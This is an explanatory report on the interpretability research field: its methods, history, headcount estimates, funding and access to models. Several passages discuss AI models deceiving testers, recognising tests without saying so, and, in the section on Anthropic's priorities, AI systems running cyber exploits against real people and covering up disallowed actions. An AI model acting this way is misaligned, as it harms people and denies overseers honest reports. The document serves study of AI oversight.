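# The size of the interpretability field and its norms of openness, peer review and collaboration

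## What interpretability research is and who does it

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how a model produces its outputs. Most of the models studied are now large language models, which continue a text one fragment at a time and underlie chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT. Some researchers study a model from outside, by changing the input and watching the output. Those who do mechanistic interpretability study the numbers inside the model and try to identify the computations those numbers carry out. Nobody has a complete account of the computation in any commercial language model. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, a review from the University of Amsterdam (Bereska and Gavves, 2024), describes such an account of a network as the field's most ambitious goal, perhaps one as explicit as the outline a programmer sketches before writing code.

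### Why a model is opaque

An engineer who wants to know why an ordinary program did something can look for the line of code that a person wrote to make it happen. A language model has no such line because its behavior comes from training. Its developers choose an architecture, a body of text and a training procedure, and the procedure adjusts billions of numbers, called parameters, until the model predicts the text well. In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the company behind Claude, repeats his co-founder Chris Olah's description of such systems as grown more than built.

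Anyone with a model's file can print every parameter but will learn almost nothing from them, because the numbers are unlabelled. Running the model produces more unlabelled numbers, called activations. As an input passes through the model's layers, each layer computes a new list of activations, often thousands of entries long, for every fragment of text. The parameters stay fixed after training, while the activations change with each input, so anything the model has computed about a particular sentence must be somewhere in the activations.

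### From activations to attribution graphs

Each position in a layer's list is a neuron, and researchers first hoped that each neuron would stand for one concept. Some do, but many respond to several unrelated things. Bereska and Gavves give the example of a neuron that is active for pictures of cats and for pictures of cars. The leading explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a model has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it represents each concept by a combination of neurons. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a commentator's guide from September 2026, illustrates this with three neurons. The first and second together mean "cat", the first and third "chair", and the second and third "bread". Three neurons form only three pairs, so pairing them adds no concepts, but a thousand neurons form 499,500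 pairs.

A list of n numbers is a point in n-dimensional space, which has room for only n directions at exact right angles to each other. But the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with n. A model can give each concept one of these directions, though reading off one concept then picks up faint traces of others. This interference does little harm if most concepts are absent most of the time.

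Bereska and Gavves describe how Anthropic researchers tested the idea in 2022 on a toy network. The network compresses a list of concepts x into a shorter list h = Wx, then approximates the original as x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Training penalises the squared error on each concept, weighted by that concept's importance. With five concepts and only two numbers to hold them, the network could store more of them in superposition as the concepts became rarer.

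A feature is a pattern in the activations that corresponds to a concept a person can name. Bereska and Gavves prefer a wider definition, in which a feature is any unit of the model's representation that does not break down into simpler independent ones, whether or not a person has a word for it. A researcher who looks only for nameable features could miss part of what the model computes. Some researchers still study individual neurons. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, report that single neurons rarely contribute two unrelated concepts at once and are easier to interpret than earlier work assumed.

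The easiest way to look for a feature is with a probe, a simple classifier that detects one chosen concept. In the basic version, a researcher collects activations from many texts about cats and averages them. In Astral Codex Ten's three-neuron example, the average is [0.8, 0, 0.35], which defines a "cat direction". The probe then measures how closely a new activation points the same way, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. An activation of [0.7, 0.1, 0.3] scores 0.99, and [0, 0.9, 0.1] scores 0.04. Anthropic used a probe of this kind on its model Claude Mythos Preview to detect the concept of being under test, and found it between 8 and 17 per cent of the time. But a probe finds only what the researcher thought to look for, and it is most reliable in contexts similar to those its examples came from.

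Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) remove the need to choose the concept beforehand. An SAE is a small network trained to rewrite an activation as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, from which the original activation can be recovered. The nonzero entries are the candidate features. A sentence about fog over San Francisco might produce one for fog, one for bridges and one for the city. To label each entry, researchers read the texts that activate it most strongly, or have another AI model read them.

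Anthropic used this method to find over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized commercial model, and Amodei thinks that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. Researchers can also turn a feature up or down and see what changes. When Anthropic amplified the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. The labels researchers give to features are still guesses. According to Astral Codex Ten, a feature labelled "God" could turn out to respond to any awe-inspiring text, or to text with no visible connection to religion.

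An SAE describes the activations at one place in the model, but not how the model computes later activations from them. A transcoder is a similar network that takes a layer's input and learns to imitate the layer's output, again using a few active features. If a "Texas" feature becomes active in a transcoder, a researcher can trace which earlier features activated it and what it adds to the layer's output. A cross-layer transcoder writes its results to several later layers, which makes long chains of influence easier to follow.

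Such a chain is a circuit, a set of connected features or components that together carry out a step of the computation. In Amodei's example from image models, a car detector combines signals from wheel detectors lower in the picture with other visual evidence. For language models, researchers draw an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others on one prompt. If the prompt asks for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, an arrow runs from a "Dallas" feature to a "Texas" feature, and further arrows run from "Texas" and "capital" to "Austin". "Texas" appears in neither the question nor the answer, so someone reading only the text would have to guess whether the model used it.

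A diagram like this is a hypothesis, and researchers test it by interfering with the model. Astral Codex Ten describes such a test with the Jacobian lens, a newer technique that finds the direction in a model's activations that most pushes it towards producing a given word later. When Claude is asked for the currency of the country that contains the Eiffel Tower, "France" is active as an intermediate step, though Claude doesn't write it. If researchers overwrite "France" with "China", Claude answers with China's currency instead.

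### From image models to language models

Olah was among the first to attempt a systematic programme of this kind, at Google and then at OpenAI. Amodei dates the early period from 2014 to 2020, when researchers studied image classifiers and found some neurons that detected cars or wheels. He took part in this history and warns that what he saw at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic colours his account. He also credits Arora and colleagues, who worked outside those companies, with describing the basic idea of superposition by 2016.

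Amodei and Olah left OpenAI to found Anthropic with others, and in 2021 the new company began applying the method to language models. Its interpretability team publishes on a website called the Transformer Circuits Thread, which lists a mathematical framework from December 2021 and a paper on induction heads from March 2022. An induction head is a component that continues repeated patterns. If "Harriet Vane" has already occurred in a text and "Harriet" appears again, the induction head makes "Vane" more likely. Superposition then held up the work, since most neurons in language models responded to a jumble of unrelated things. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which Anthropic and other groups arrived at in parallel, offered a way forward and caused much excitement in 2023. In March 2025 Anthropic published its method for tracing circuits, together with a long study of its small production model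 Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Neel Nanda, who earlier worked with Olah at Anthropic, leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. In December 2025 the team announced a change of direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a post by Smith, Nanda and six colleagues. The team described moving away from ambitious reverse-engineering and towards problems that bear directly on making advanced AI go well, and judging its work by measurable progress.

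### Who does the work

Teams inside AI companies have access to frontier models, the most capable of the day. A person who uses Claude through its website receives text, while the activations stay on Anthropic's side. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduces a method in which one copy of a language model turns an activation into a written description and a second copy turns the description back into an activation. Training rewards the pair when the result matches the original. The team used the method on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases where the model represented a situation as a test without mentioning this in its output. Outsiders could not have done that audit unless Anthropic had given them access. They can use the method on other models because the team released its code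 and trained versions for popular open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

Company teams also have computing power that few others can afford. But they are not independent of their employer. The company owns the models they study and decides what they may publish about them, and its needs shape their research agenda.

A few start-ups work on interpretability as a business. One of them, Goodfire, makes its case in *On Optimism for Interpretability* with the example of an April 2025 update to ChatGPT that made the chatbot flatter its users to an extreme degree, a fault discovered only when users reported it after release. A start-up can work solely on interpretability, which no large AI company does. It also has something to sell, so its optimism deserves some skepticism. Start-ups are not always independent of the large companies, either. Amodei wrote in 2025 that Anthropic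 was investing in interpretability start-ups.

In university groups, a doctoral student can spend years on a question that no product depends on. Amodei thinks interpretability suits universities because it resembles basic science and many parts of it don't need a huge computing budget. Non-profits such as EleutherAI, which trains and releases its own language models, can choose questions for their public value and have no commercial model to defend. Independent researchers have the most freedom, but usually the least money and the fewest colleagues to catch their mistakes. All three groups depend heavily on open-weight models, so in part of their work they assume that findings from these models carry over to the larger closed ones.

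The groups that do this research overlap. Anthropic's Fellows Program pays and mentors outside researchers for some months. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) for October presents one result of the programme, an improved Jacobian lens from a project that Kola Ayonrinde led. The project's code and lenses are public, and Neuronpedia, a website where anyone can browse a model's features, hosts a demonstration on an open-weight model. Shone and Dunlap's study of neurons came out of the same programme and also used open-weight models.

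### The race Amodei described

Amodei's case for urgency starts with the risk that ordinary testing will miss a dangerous model. Training might produce a model that deceives people or seeks power, and a deceptive model could behave well because someone is testing it. He compares relying on behaviour alone to finding out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them. Evidence from inside the model would be a separate check, as long as developers do not train the model against that evidence. Doing so might only teach the model to pass the check. He hopes for something like a brain scan that would reveal a wide range of faults before release, including tendencies to lie and weaknesses that allow misuse.

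Amodei had some evidence that this could work. In an experiment at Anthropic, one team planted a fault in a model and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. That is encouraging, but everyone in the exercise knew there was a fault to find. Amodei conceded that nobody had yet seen solid evidence of deception or power-seeking in realistic conditions.

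Interpretability is urgent because of how soon powerful AI might arrive. Amodei expected that AI systems equal to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027, and he called it basically unacceptable to be ignorant of how such systems work. Interpretability was therefore in a race with model capability. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. In the same essay, Amodei bet that a sophisticated and reliable diagnostic tool would exist within five to ten years, between 2030 and 2035. The goal and the forecast describe slightly different things, but they are similar enough that the company's goal looks much more ambitious than its chief executive's forecast.

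Anthropic's 2026 statements are more about using interpretability than about that goal. In his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had begun to use these techniques to audit new models for signs of deception and scheming before release. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity* (Kahn, 2026) dates the essay to 26 January, and the blog post *soup of numbers and operations* reproduces the passage. In the May version of its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of dated goals, Anthropic said it would include interpretability findings in its assessments of model behaviour by 1 October. On 19 October it reported that interpretability had become an important part of those assessments and that all recent system cards, the documents it publishes about each model, included interpretability evidence. It then retired the wider alignment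 goal that had included this commitment, while it considered which goals work best.

Neither version of the roadmap mentions the 2027 target or gives the share of problems that interpretability detects. A method can appear in every system card and still miss most of a model's problems, so these reports do not show how close the goal is.

Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December that Claude and other AI systems have carried out cyber exploits against real people and systems and have tried to cover up disallowed actions. He added that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so their text is a poorer guide to what they are doing. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic delayed training its next frontier model by at least six weeks and is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and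 security projects.

Lindsey reports that Anthropic's interpretability team, which had mainly aimed to understand models completely, now prioritizes work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier. The shift may even help with the 2027 goal, which was to detect problems, because a team can detect a fair number of them without fully understanding the model.

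## How many people work on interpretability

Probably a few hundred people do interpretability research full-time. Nobody has taken a proper census, and the published figures measure different things, from staff numbers to workshop attendance. In April 2024, Chris Olah and four colleagues on Anthropic's interpretability team estimated that there were "perhaps 50 full time positions" in mechanistic interpretability. Their team had 17 people, including ten hired in 2023 if none of them had left.

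### McAleese's count of organisations

Stephen McAleese made a much more detailed count in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (September 2025). He wanted to measure all of AI safety, the research and policy work that aims to reduce the dangers of advanced AI. Interpretability is one category in his table of technical organisations. He counted in full-time equivalents (FTEs), so two people working half time count as one.

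McAleese used each organisation's team page, LinkedIn profile and publications to make what he calls an intuitive guess of its size. His first version listed 70 technical organisations with 620 active FTEs. A reader noticed that Apart Research was in the table twice, at 10 and at 40. McAleese replaced the two rows with one of 30, and the active total became 604. He counted about 500 more FTEs in non-technical work such as policy and advocacy.

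Ten of the rows have the label "interpretability":

| Organisation | Founded | FTEs |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2021 | 40 |
| Goodfire | 2024 | 29 |
| Transluce | 2024 | 15 |
| David Bau's group (Northeastern University) | 2022 | 12 |
| Timaeus | 2023 | 8 |
| Max Tegmark's group (MIT) | 2022 | 5 |
| Tilde | 2024 | 5 |
| Guide Labs | 2024 | 4 |
| Simplex | 2024 | 2 |
| Decode Research | 2024 | 2 |

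The interpretability rows in McAleese's table add up to 122 FTEs, about a fifth of the active total. Anthropic and Goodfire account for 69 of these, so the sum's accuracy depends mostly on those two rows.

McAleese also fitted an exponential curve to his FTE figures for all technical safety work and got growth of 21 per cent a year. This rate reflects the founding of new organisations rather than hiring at existing ones, because he knew only each organisation's size in 2025 and assumed it had been that size since it was founded. His figures therefore include 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010, the year it started. A reader who remembered 2015 thought that at most 30 people worldwide were doing this kind of research then, and McAleese agreed that his figure of about 50 for that year was too high.

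Applied to the interpretability rows, the same assumption gives 40 FTEs in 2021, 57 in 2022, 65 in 2023 and 122 in 2024. Growth then stops, because none of the ten organisations started in 2025. This history is wrong, since Anthropic's team had 17 people in April 2024, not 40. McAleese suggested that it might be more realistic to assume that every organisation starts at one FTE and grows linearly. That would put Anthropic at about 30 in 2024, which is closer but still too high. So the 21 per cent is some evidence of how often people start safety organisations, but very little evidence of how fast interpretability teams grow.

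McAleese's estimate of technical safety FTEs rose from 300 in 2022 to 600 three years later, or about 26 per cent a year, but some of the increase comes from better searching. For example, the newer table lists David Bau's group as founded in 2022, but the group had no row of its own in the older table.

Another reader of the 2025 analysis noticed that McAleese's figures for past years were higher than in his previous count. The reader argued that if McAleese keeps discovering people who had been in the field for years, he is probably missing some now, and the present total could be 50 to 100 per cent too low. McAleese replied that the new list has more organisations and that the new model counts them at their full present size from the start. The change of model is a good answer, since it raises the early figures even if no new researchers were found, but the longer list is a weaker one,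 because the reader would expect McAleese to find more organisations.

### Errors in both directions

The table lists no interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind or OpenAI. McAleese puts all 30 of Google DeepMind's FTEs under miscellaneous safety research and all 15 of OpenAI's under the safety of language models. The total of 122 therefore excludes Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind, one of the best known in the field.

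McAleese's table counts all 40 FTEs at Anthropic as interpretability, although the company also has alignment researchers. When a reader asked why the figures for Anthropic and Google DeepMind were so small, McAleese answered that he had included teams working full-time on technical safety or interpretability, and had judged their size partly from what they published. The 40 might be a fair estimate of the interpretability team, in which case the table omits Anthropic's alignment researchers, or it might cover both groups and overstate interpretability.

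Universities are probably the largest gap. The table omits Mor Geva, who works on mechanistic interpretability at Tel Aviv University, and the University of Amsterdam, where Bereska and Gavves wrote their review of the field. A reader also complained that many Chinese groups were missing, including some that describe their work as AI safety. The technical table lists only one group at a Chinese university, Yaodong Yang's at Peking University.

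In reply to the question *What happened to the 'only 400 people work in AI safety/governance' number*, McAleese wrote that he suspected the number of academics had grown faster than the number of people at the newer organisations, and that the real total could be much higher. A search for safety organisations will miss a doctoral student who studies the inside of language models and may never use the words "AI safety".

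The reader who raised the Chinese groups also worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which McAleese put at 10 FTEs. The reader called this a major undercount and estimated 18. The centre isn't an interpretability group, but McAleese sized those groups by the same method, so an 80 per cent error in a row that an insider could check is worrying. However, one row is a small sample, and people are more likely to write in when they feel undercounted.

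The 2025 table also has no row for people outside the listed organisations. McAleese's 2022 count included 80 such people, among them independent researchers, students and participants in training programmes.

Other errors inflate the count. Not everyone at a start-up does research; a company like Goodfire also needs people to build products and run the office. The reader from the Center for Human-Compatible AI acknowledged this but expected undercounting to be the larger error. That seems right for interpretability, since many of the uncounted people are at universities and two of the largest AI companies.

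### Interest and manuscripts

Some estimates are larger. In July 2025 Rob Wiblin interviewed Nanda for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice. Wiblin said mechanistic interpretability had grown from "probably a handful of people" five years earlier to "potentially hundreds of people who are involved today". He was introducing the interview, not reporting a count, and "involved" could include a student who spends one summer on a project.

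The mechanistic interpretability workshop at NeurIPS 2025, one of the largest machine learning conferences, had over 600 attendees, according to *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability* by Lee and Arcuschin Moreno, the organisers of the next workshop. That is about five people for every FTE in McAleese's interpretability rows. But anyone at the conference who is curious about the subject can walk in between other sessions, and many full-time researchers don't attend. Attendance is a good measure of interest, and far more people want to hear about interpretability than have a job in it.

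Submissions have grown faster than any plausible count of people. The first of these workshops received 143 manuscripts in 2024, the second 320 in 2025 and the third 801 in 2026. If jobs had grown in proportion, the 50 positions of April 2024 would have become 280 by the summer of 2026. Submissions are a poor basis for estimating jobs, even if this figure is not absurd. One person can send several papers, a paper can have one author or ten, and AI tools have made manuscripts much easier to write.

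### Team sizes in 2026

Companies' own staff numbers would be the best evidence, but few are available. Anthropic's job advertisement *Research Scientist, Interpretability*, which was online in March 2026, describes the team's work but doesn't give its size. In another advertisement, for a research manager, Anthropic says it is "actively growing" its team of research engineers and research scientists. The April 2024 count of 17 people is therefore still the most reliable figure for the team, though it is more than two years old.

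The first of these advertisements also shows why a headcount would be hard to interpret. Anthropic's interpretability researchers often work with two other teams, Alignment Science and Societal Impacts. They also have a project with the Pretraining team on model architectures that are easier to understand. When Anthropic announced it in 2024, the plan was to embed the working group in both the Interpretability and Pretraining teams. If someone in Pretraining spends a third of her time on the project, she adds a third of an FTE to the field, but a count of the interpretability team's staff would leave her out.

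Temporary researchers also complicate the count. In June 2026 Anthropic published notes by Der, Kamath and Thompson on a new kind of sparse autoencoder, a project from its Fellows Program. Fellows may leave the field when their term ends, so whether a count includes them depends on when it is taken.

Google DeepMind has more than one interpretability team. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that Been Kim runs another, which helped extract new chess concepts from AlphaZero and teach them to grandmasters. Nanda's team announced its change of direction in a December 2025 post with eight authors, which gives a rough idea of the team's size. A reader of McAleese's analysis thought Google DeepMind's whole safety team had more than 40 people, rather than the 30 listed in the table.

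McAleese's count of 29 FTEs at Goodfire is probably out of date. Goodfire has announced an investment of $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion, and a research company with that much new money is likely to hire. OpenAI explored buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion after its own AI caused security breaches in the summer of 2026, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. If such a purchase went through and McAleese kept his present labels, Goodfire's staff would move into OpenAI's row, which he labels language model safety, and his interpretability total would drop from 122 to 93 even though nobody's work had changed.

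OpenAI is the hardest of the four to estimate because McAleese's figure of 15 FTEs covers all its technical safety research, and he doesn't say how many of them work on interpretability.

### Compared with everyone else at Anthropic

One fair way to judge the size of a field of a few hundred people is to compare its researchers with others at the same company, who work on the same models and draw on the same budget. Anthropic had roughly 2,300 employees at the end of 2025, according to Observer's *The 14 Executives Now Driving Anthropic’s Future After Its Labs Buildout* (2026). McAleese's 40 FTEs would be 1.7 per cent of them.

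The two numbers are a few months apart, and Observer reports that the company had more than doubled in size within months, so the share may have been 3.5 per cent or more at the time of McAleese's count. The 2,300 also include everyone on the payroll, so a comparison with research staff alone would be better and would give a higher share. But the conclusion doesn't depend much on these details. Even an interpretability team of 100 would have been only about 4 per cent of Anthropic at the end of 2025, and Anthropic puts unusual emphasis on this research.

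McAleese compares AI safety with big technical projects of the past. He gives about 3,000 researchers for the Human Genome Project and about 2,000 for the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine. He got these figures from ChatGPT with web search, so they are accurate to an order of magnitude at most. The total in his interpretability rows is about one twenty-fifth of his figure for the genome project.

### A low and a high estimate

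This evidence can be turned into a range, as long as the guesses involved are stated openly. The range here is for September 2025, when McAleese published his table, and covers people who work mainly on the inside of AI models. The estimate would be higher if it included people who study models only from the outside.

| Group | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 31 | 72 |
| Seven start-ups and non-profits in McAleese's table | 49 | 117 |
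| Bau's and Tegmark's groups | 17 | 31 |
| Google DeepMind | 8 | 20 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 8 |
| Other university groups | 0 | 150 |
| Independent researchers and trainees | 0 | 40 |
| Total | 105 | 438 |

The low estimate starts with the 17 people on Anthropic's team in April 2024 and adds ten a year, the rate at which the team grew in 2023. It assumes that three quarters of the 65 FTEs at the start-ups and non-profits do research. It uses McAleese's figures for Bau's and Tegmark's groups, and for Google DeepMind it counts only the eight people who wrote the December post. It leaves out everyone else. This is certainly too strict, since it omits Geva and the Amsterdam researchers, but it gives a lower bound.

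The high estimate multiplies the FTE count in each of McAleese's ten interpretability rows by 1.8, assuming he undercounted them all as much as he undercounted the Center for Human-Compatible AI. It counts half of a 40-person safety team at Google DeepMind and half of the 15 people at OpenAI as working on interpretability. It also includes 40 independent researchers and trainees, half the number McAleese listed for all of technical safety in 2022.

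The high estimate assumes thirty groups of five people at the other universities. The group size is that of Tegmark's group in McAleese's table, but the number of groups is a guess. Assuming sixty groups instead would add 150 people and bring the high estimate to nearly 600.

A reasonable single estimate of the number of people working on interpretability in September 2025 is about 200. This is well above McAleese's 122, to allow for what his table omits, but it doesn't require every row of the table to be wrong by 80 per cent.

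The field has very likely grown since then, though nobody knows by how much. At 21 per cent a year, the low estimate would reach about 127 by September 2026. Anthropic's team may have grown much faster. If McAleese's figure of 40 is right, the team more than doubled in the 17 months after April 2024, a rate of roughly 80 per cent a year. If the whole field grew that fast, the high estimate would approach 800, but that figure depends on several generous assumptions, and about 300 is more believable.

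Current staff figures from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Goodfire would narrow the range. A careful count of university groups would narrow it more, because they account for 150 of the 333-person difference between the low and high estimates.

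## Why the field is small and whether it should be larger

A few hundred people seems very few for a problem that might determine whether advanced AI is safe, but whether it is too few depends partly on why there aren't more. If people stay away because they can't find a teacher or a job, funding both would bring in researchers who could do useful work. But if they stay away because the problem is close to hopeless, the same money would mostly add people who make no progress.

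### A young field with few teachers

Amodei recalls that for decades the conventional view was that nobody could understand the inside of a neural network. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he had always heard the same and found it depressing, until he came across Olah's work on image models. He also thinks the culture of machine learning discourages people from looking inside networks. Machine learning's great successes came from giving simple, flexible algorithms enormous amounts of data and computing power, so researchers got used to asking only whether the output was good. Amodei sees some outright resistance among academics, and mentions reports that a conference rejected a popular interpretability workshop on a pretext.

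Students now seem eager to study interpretability. Mark Crovella, a computer scientist at Boston University, said in a May 2025 article in the Greek newspaper Eleftheros Typos, *Η Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη που δεν καταλαβαίνουμε*, that the field strongly attracts his students, who find it exciting and hope to make models safer. That autumn, Goodfire gave guest lectures at Stanford. Over 600 people attended a single workshop in 2025, so lack of interest is a poor explanation for the field's size.

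Experienced supervisors are scarcer than students. About 50 people worked full-time on mechanistic interpretability in April 2024, and by September 2025 the field had about 200 researchers. If all 50 had stayed, there would have been three newcomers with less than a year and a half in their posts for each of them. The real ratio is probably lower, because the 200 also includes people doing other work on the inside of models. But the field had only a handful of people in 2020, so few can have more than five years' experience.

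### From a course to a job

A newcomer might start with a course such as ARENA, which teaches the programming needed to train language models and study their internals. The next step is often a mentored programme. MATS pairs participants with established researchers for a few months, Anthropic has its Fellows Program, and Goodfire has announced a fellowship.

Smith and colleagues describe several MATS projects that they supervised at Google DeepMind. In one, Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin wanted to know what a language model learns when its developers train it to reason at length before answering. They compared a reasoning model word by word with the base model it came from and found that the two mostly agreed. The big differences came at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning "Wait", where the reasoning model corrects itself. When the researchers supplied the "Wait",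 the base model was decent at correcting itself too.

This suggested that the base model already had the skill but didn't use it at the right times. To test this, Venhoff and Arcuschin had the base model write the answer and used the reasoning model only to signal when to backtrack. The hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. Arcuschin has since become an organiser of the field's main workshop.

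A project like this needs a supervisor who can tell which odd results are worth pursuing. Smith and colleagues say that it is easy to spend months on something fascinating but unimportant. They give themselves about two weeks to find promising results in a new direction, and recommend then checking in with someone outside the project. They also advise less experienced researchers against following curiosity alone. If a programme doubled its places without adding supervisors, each participant would get half as much of this advice.

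Even well-trained newcomers face a small job market. If the field has 300 people and grows by 21 per cent in a year, it adds 63 posts. At 80 per cent, the rate at which Anthropic's team may have grown, it would add 240. Experienced researchers changing employers would fill some of these posts but vacate others, so the figures are only a rough guide to a newcomer's chances. They still suggest that a shortage of jobs, as well as of teachers, limits the field, at least if growth is nearer the lower rate.

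### The money

Private money has arrived quickly. The start-up Goodfire raised $207 million in three rounds over a year and a half. *Goodfire raises $7M seed* (Deng, 2024) announced the first round, of $7 million, on 15 August 2024. *Goodfire Lands $50 Million Series A* (SVDaily, 2025) reported the second, of $50 million, in April 2025. Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* announced the third, of $150 million, on 5 February 2026.

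Anthropic took part in Goodfire's April 2025 round, and SVDaily quotes Amodei calling mechanistic interpretability one of the best bets for making neural networks understandable and steerable. Anthropic invested only $1 million, or 2 per cent of the round, according to *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家 that relays reporting by The Information. It was still Anthropic's first direct investment in another start-up.

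OpenAI was interested in buying Goodfire, but no acquisition followed. IT之家 reports that Goodfire's managers thought the company might be worth more in the long run if it stayed independent and sold its technology to several AI developers. Investors and customers will evidently pay for interpretability when a company can turn it into a product, but that doesn't help a university group whose research has no buyer.

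Philanthropic grants are much smaller. Schmidt Sciences, Eric and Wendy Schmidt's foundation, invited proposals for an interpretability pilot in 2026. According to UCSC's *Open call* (2026), the grants range from $300,000 to $1 million for projects of one to three years, and universities can use no more than 10 per cent for indirect costs such as buildings and administration. Spread over three years, the largest grant comes to about $333,000 a year, perhaps enough for three or four doctoral students. Goodfire's February round, in which Eric Schmidt also invested, was as large as 150 of these $1 million grants.

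*New RFP on Interpretability from Schmidt Sciences* describes a pilot that funds methods for detecting deceptive behaviour in language models and then steering the models away from it. It asks for tools that outperform alternative methods. Schmidt Sciences may invest significantly more if the pilot shows meaningful progress. This seems a sensible way to fund a field whose prospects are in dispute, though the foundation cannot learn much from a three-year project before 2029.

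Schmidt Sciences had a second call, on the science of trustworthy AI, with a deadline of 17 May 2026. It offered up to $1 million in one tier and $1 million to $5 million in another. The call covered ways to understand, predict and control the risks of frontier systems, so interpretability proposals had to compete with other approaches.

Amodei's proposals for governments involve rules more than grants. He wants companies to disclose how they use interpretability to test models before release, so that they can learn from each other. He opposes a legal duty to run such tests, because the methods are too immature for a law to specify. He also supports controls on chip exports to China, and argues that a lead of one or two years would give democracies time to work on interpretability before they build the most powerful systems.

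### Better-paid work and closed models

Someone who can train a large model and examine its activations could also get a job making models more capable. That work probably pays better than a university post or a fellowship. The difference in pay may be small at Anthropic or Google DeepMind, since each employs people to do both kinds of work. Attention may also influence people's choice, since interpretability gets less of it than the constant stream of new models, as Amodei notes.

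Goodfire's account of its early days describes what some people gave up to join. Its chief scientist, Tom McGrath, left a research team he led at Google DeepMind. Others left start-ups and non-profits they had founded, or put academic careers on hold, and for months they all worked in a windowless room. The company's later valuation of $1.25 billion must have made up for some of this, but nobody could count on it when they joined.

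Limited access to large models also holds people back, or at least restricts what they can study. Smith and colleagues think Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic has succeeded partly because it is among the first to look inside each new frontier model and can read records of the model's training, so it has many easy discoveries to make. An outsider has to wait for an open-weight model that shows the same behaviour. Outsiders can still do a lot with simple methods, which need less computing power. Goodfire has extracted activations from a model with a trillion parameters, but few university groups have as much money as Goodfire.

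In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to let researchers from Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire work with its internal models and systems under a new programme. Depending on the assessment, they may receive source code, training data and versions of a model saved during its training, and may speak with staff, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

The programme is narrower than many researchers expected after Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four groups seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that it expects to work more closely with the groups and that assessors can ask to speak to more staff, as Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI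 announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports. Even if the groups had full access, the programme would do little for doctoral students elsewhere.

### What one more researcher adds

Arguments that a small field needs more people usually rest on how important, tractable and neglected its problem is. In a simple model of how these factors interact, solving the whole problem has value V, and n researchers solve a share k·ln n of it, where k is the tractability. Each doubling of the field then brings the same amount of progress, and one more researcher adds about Vk/n in value.

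If a field of 300 people and a field of 3,000 work on equally important and equally tractable problems, an extra person adds ten times as much to the smaller field. That advantage disappears if the smaller field's problem is only a tenth as tractable. High stakes make a problem more valuable to solve, but they aren't evidence that it is tractable. A field's small size can even be a warning, since talented people may have looked at the problem and decided that they wouldn't get far.

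The warning is weaker if something else explains why so few people work in the field. Interpretability is young and short of supervisors, and its best material belongs to a few companies. Either condition would keep a field small even if its problem were easy, so interpretability's size is poor evidence that the work is hopeless. The model also gives every newcomer equal weight, although in a field with few supervisors, someone who can supervise others adds much more than a beginner. The remaining step is to estimate k from what interpretability researchers have achieved.

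### A medium big deal

Amodei wrote in April 2025 that some academics and independent researchers work on interpretability, but that "we need many more". He thought the discovery of circuits had opened up many directions, and he encouraged neuroscientists in particular to switch, because data from artificial networks is much easier to collect than data from brains. He also urged Google DeepMind and OpenAI to spend more on interpretability, and warned them that Anthropic would try to turn it into a commercial advantage. His company hires these researchers and invests in them, so he has an interest in there being more. He argues that the field can be useful without succeeding completely, because every advance makes it somewhat easier to diagnose a model.

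Nanda was once more ambitious than that. One early project that inspired him was on a small network trained on modular addition, the arithmetic a clock does when it goes from 12 back to 1. He found from its parameters that the network represented numbers as waves and added them with trigonometric identities, such as cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b. Because waves repeat, the sums wrap around automatically. This fully explained how the network solved the problem, using a method nobody had given it, and he hoped researchers could take this kind of understanding very far in larger models.

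By July 2025 he thought the ambitious vision hadn't worked out very well. He told 80,000 Hours that he had gone from seeing a low chance that interpretability was "an incredibly big deal" to seeing a high chance that it was "a medium big deal". He no longer expects it to guarantee that a model isn't deceptive, because the deception could always be in the part nobody understands. He doubts that any other method can guarantee this either.

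Nanda can lower his hopes and still argue against any large cut in the field, because a more modest goal may be likely enough to succeed to be worth as much. With invented numbers, a 5 per cent chance of complete understanding worth 100 units has the same expected value as a 50 per cent chance of something worth 10. The change matters more for what researchers should work on than for how many of them there should be.

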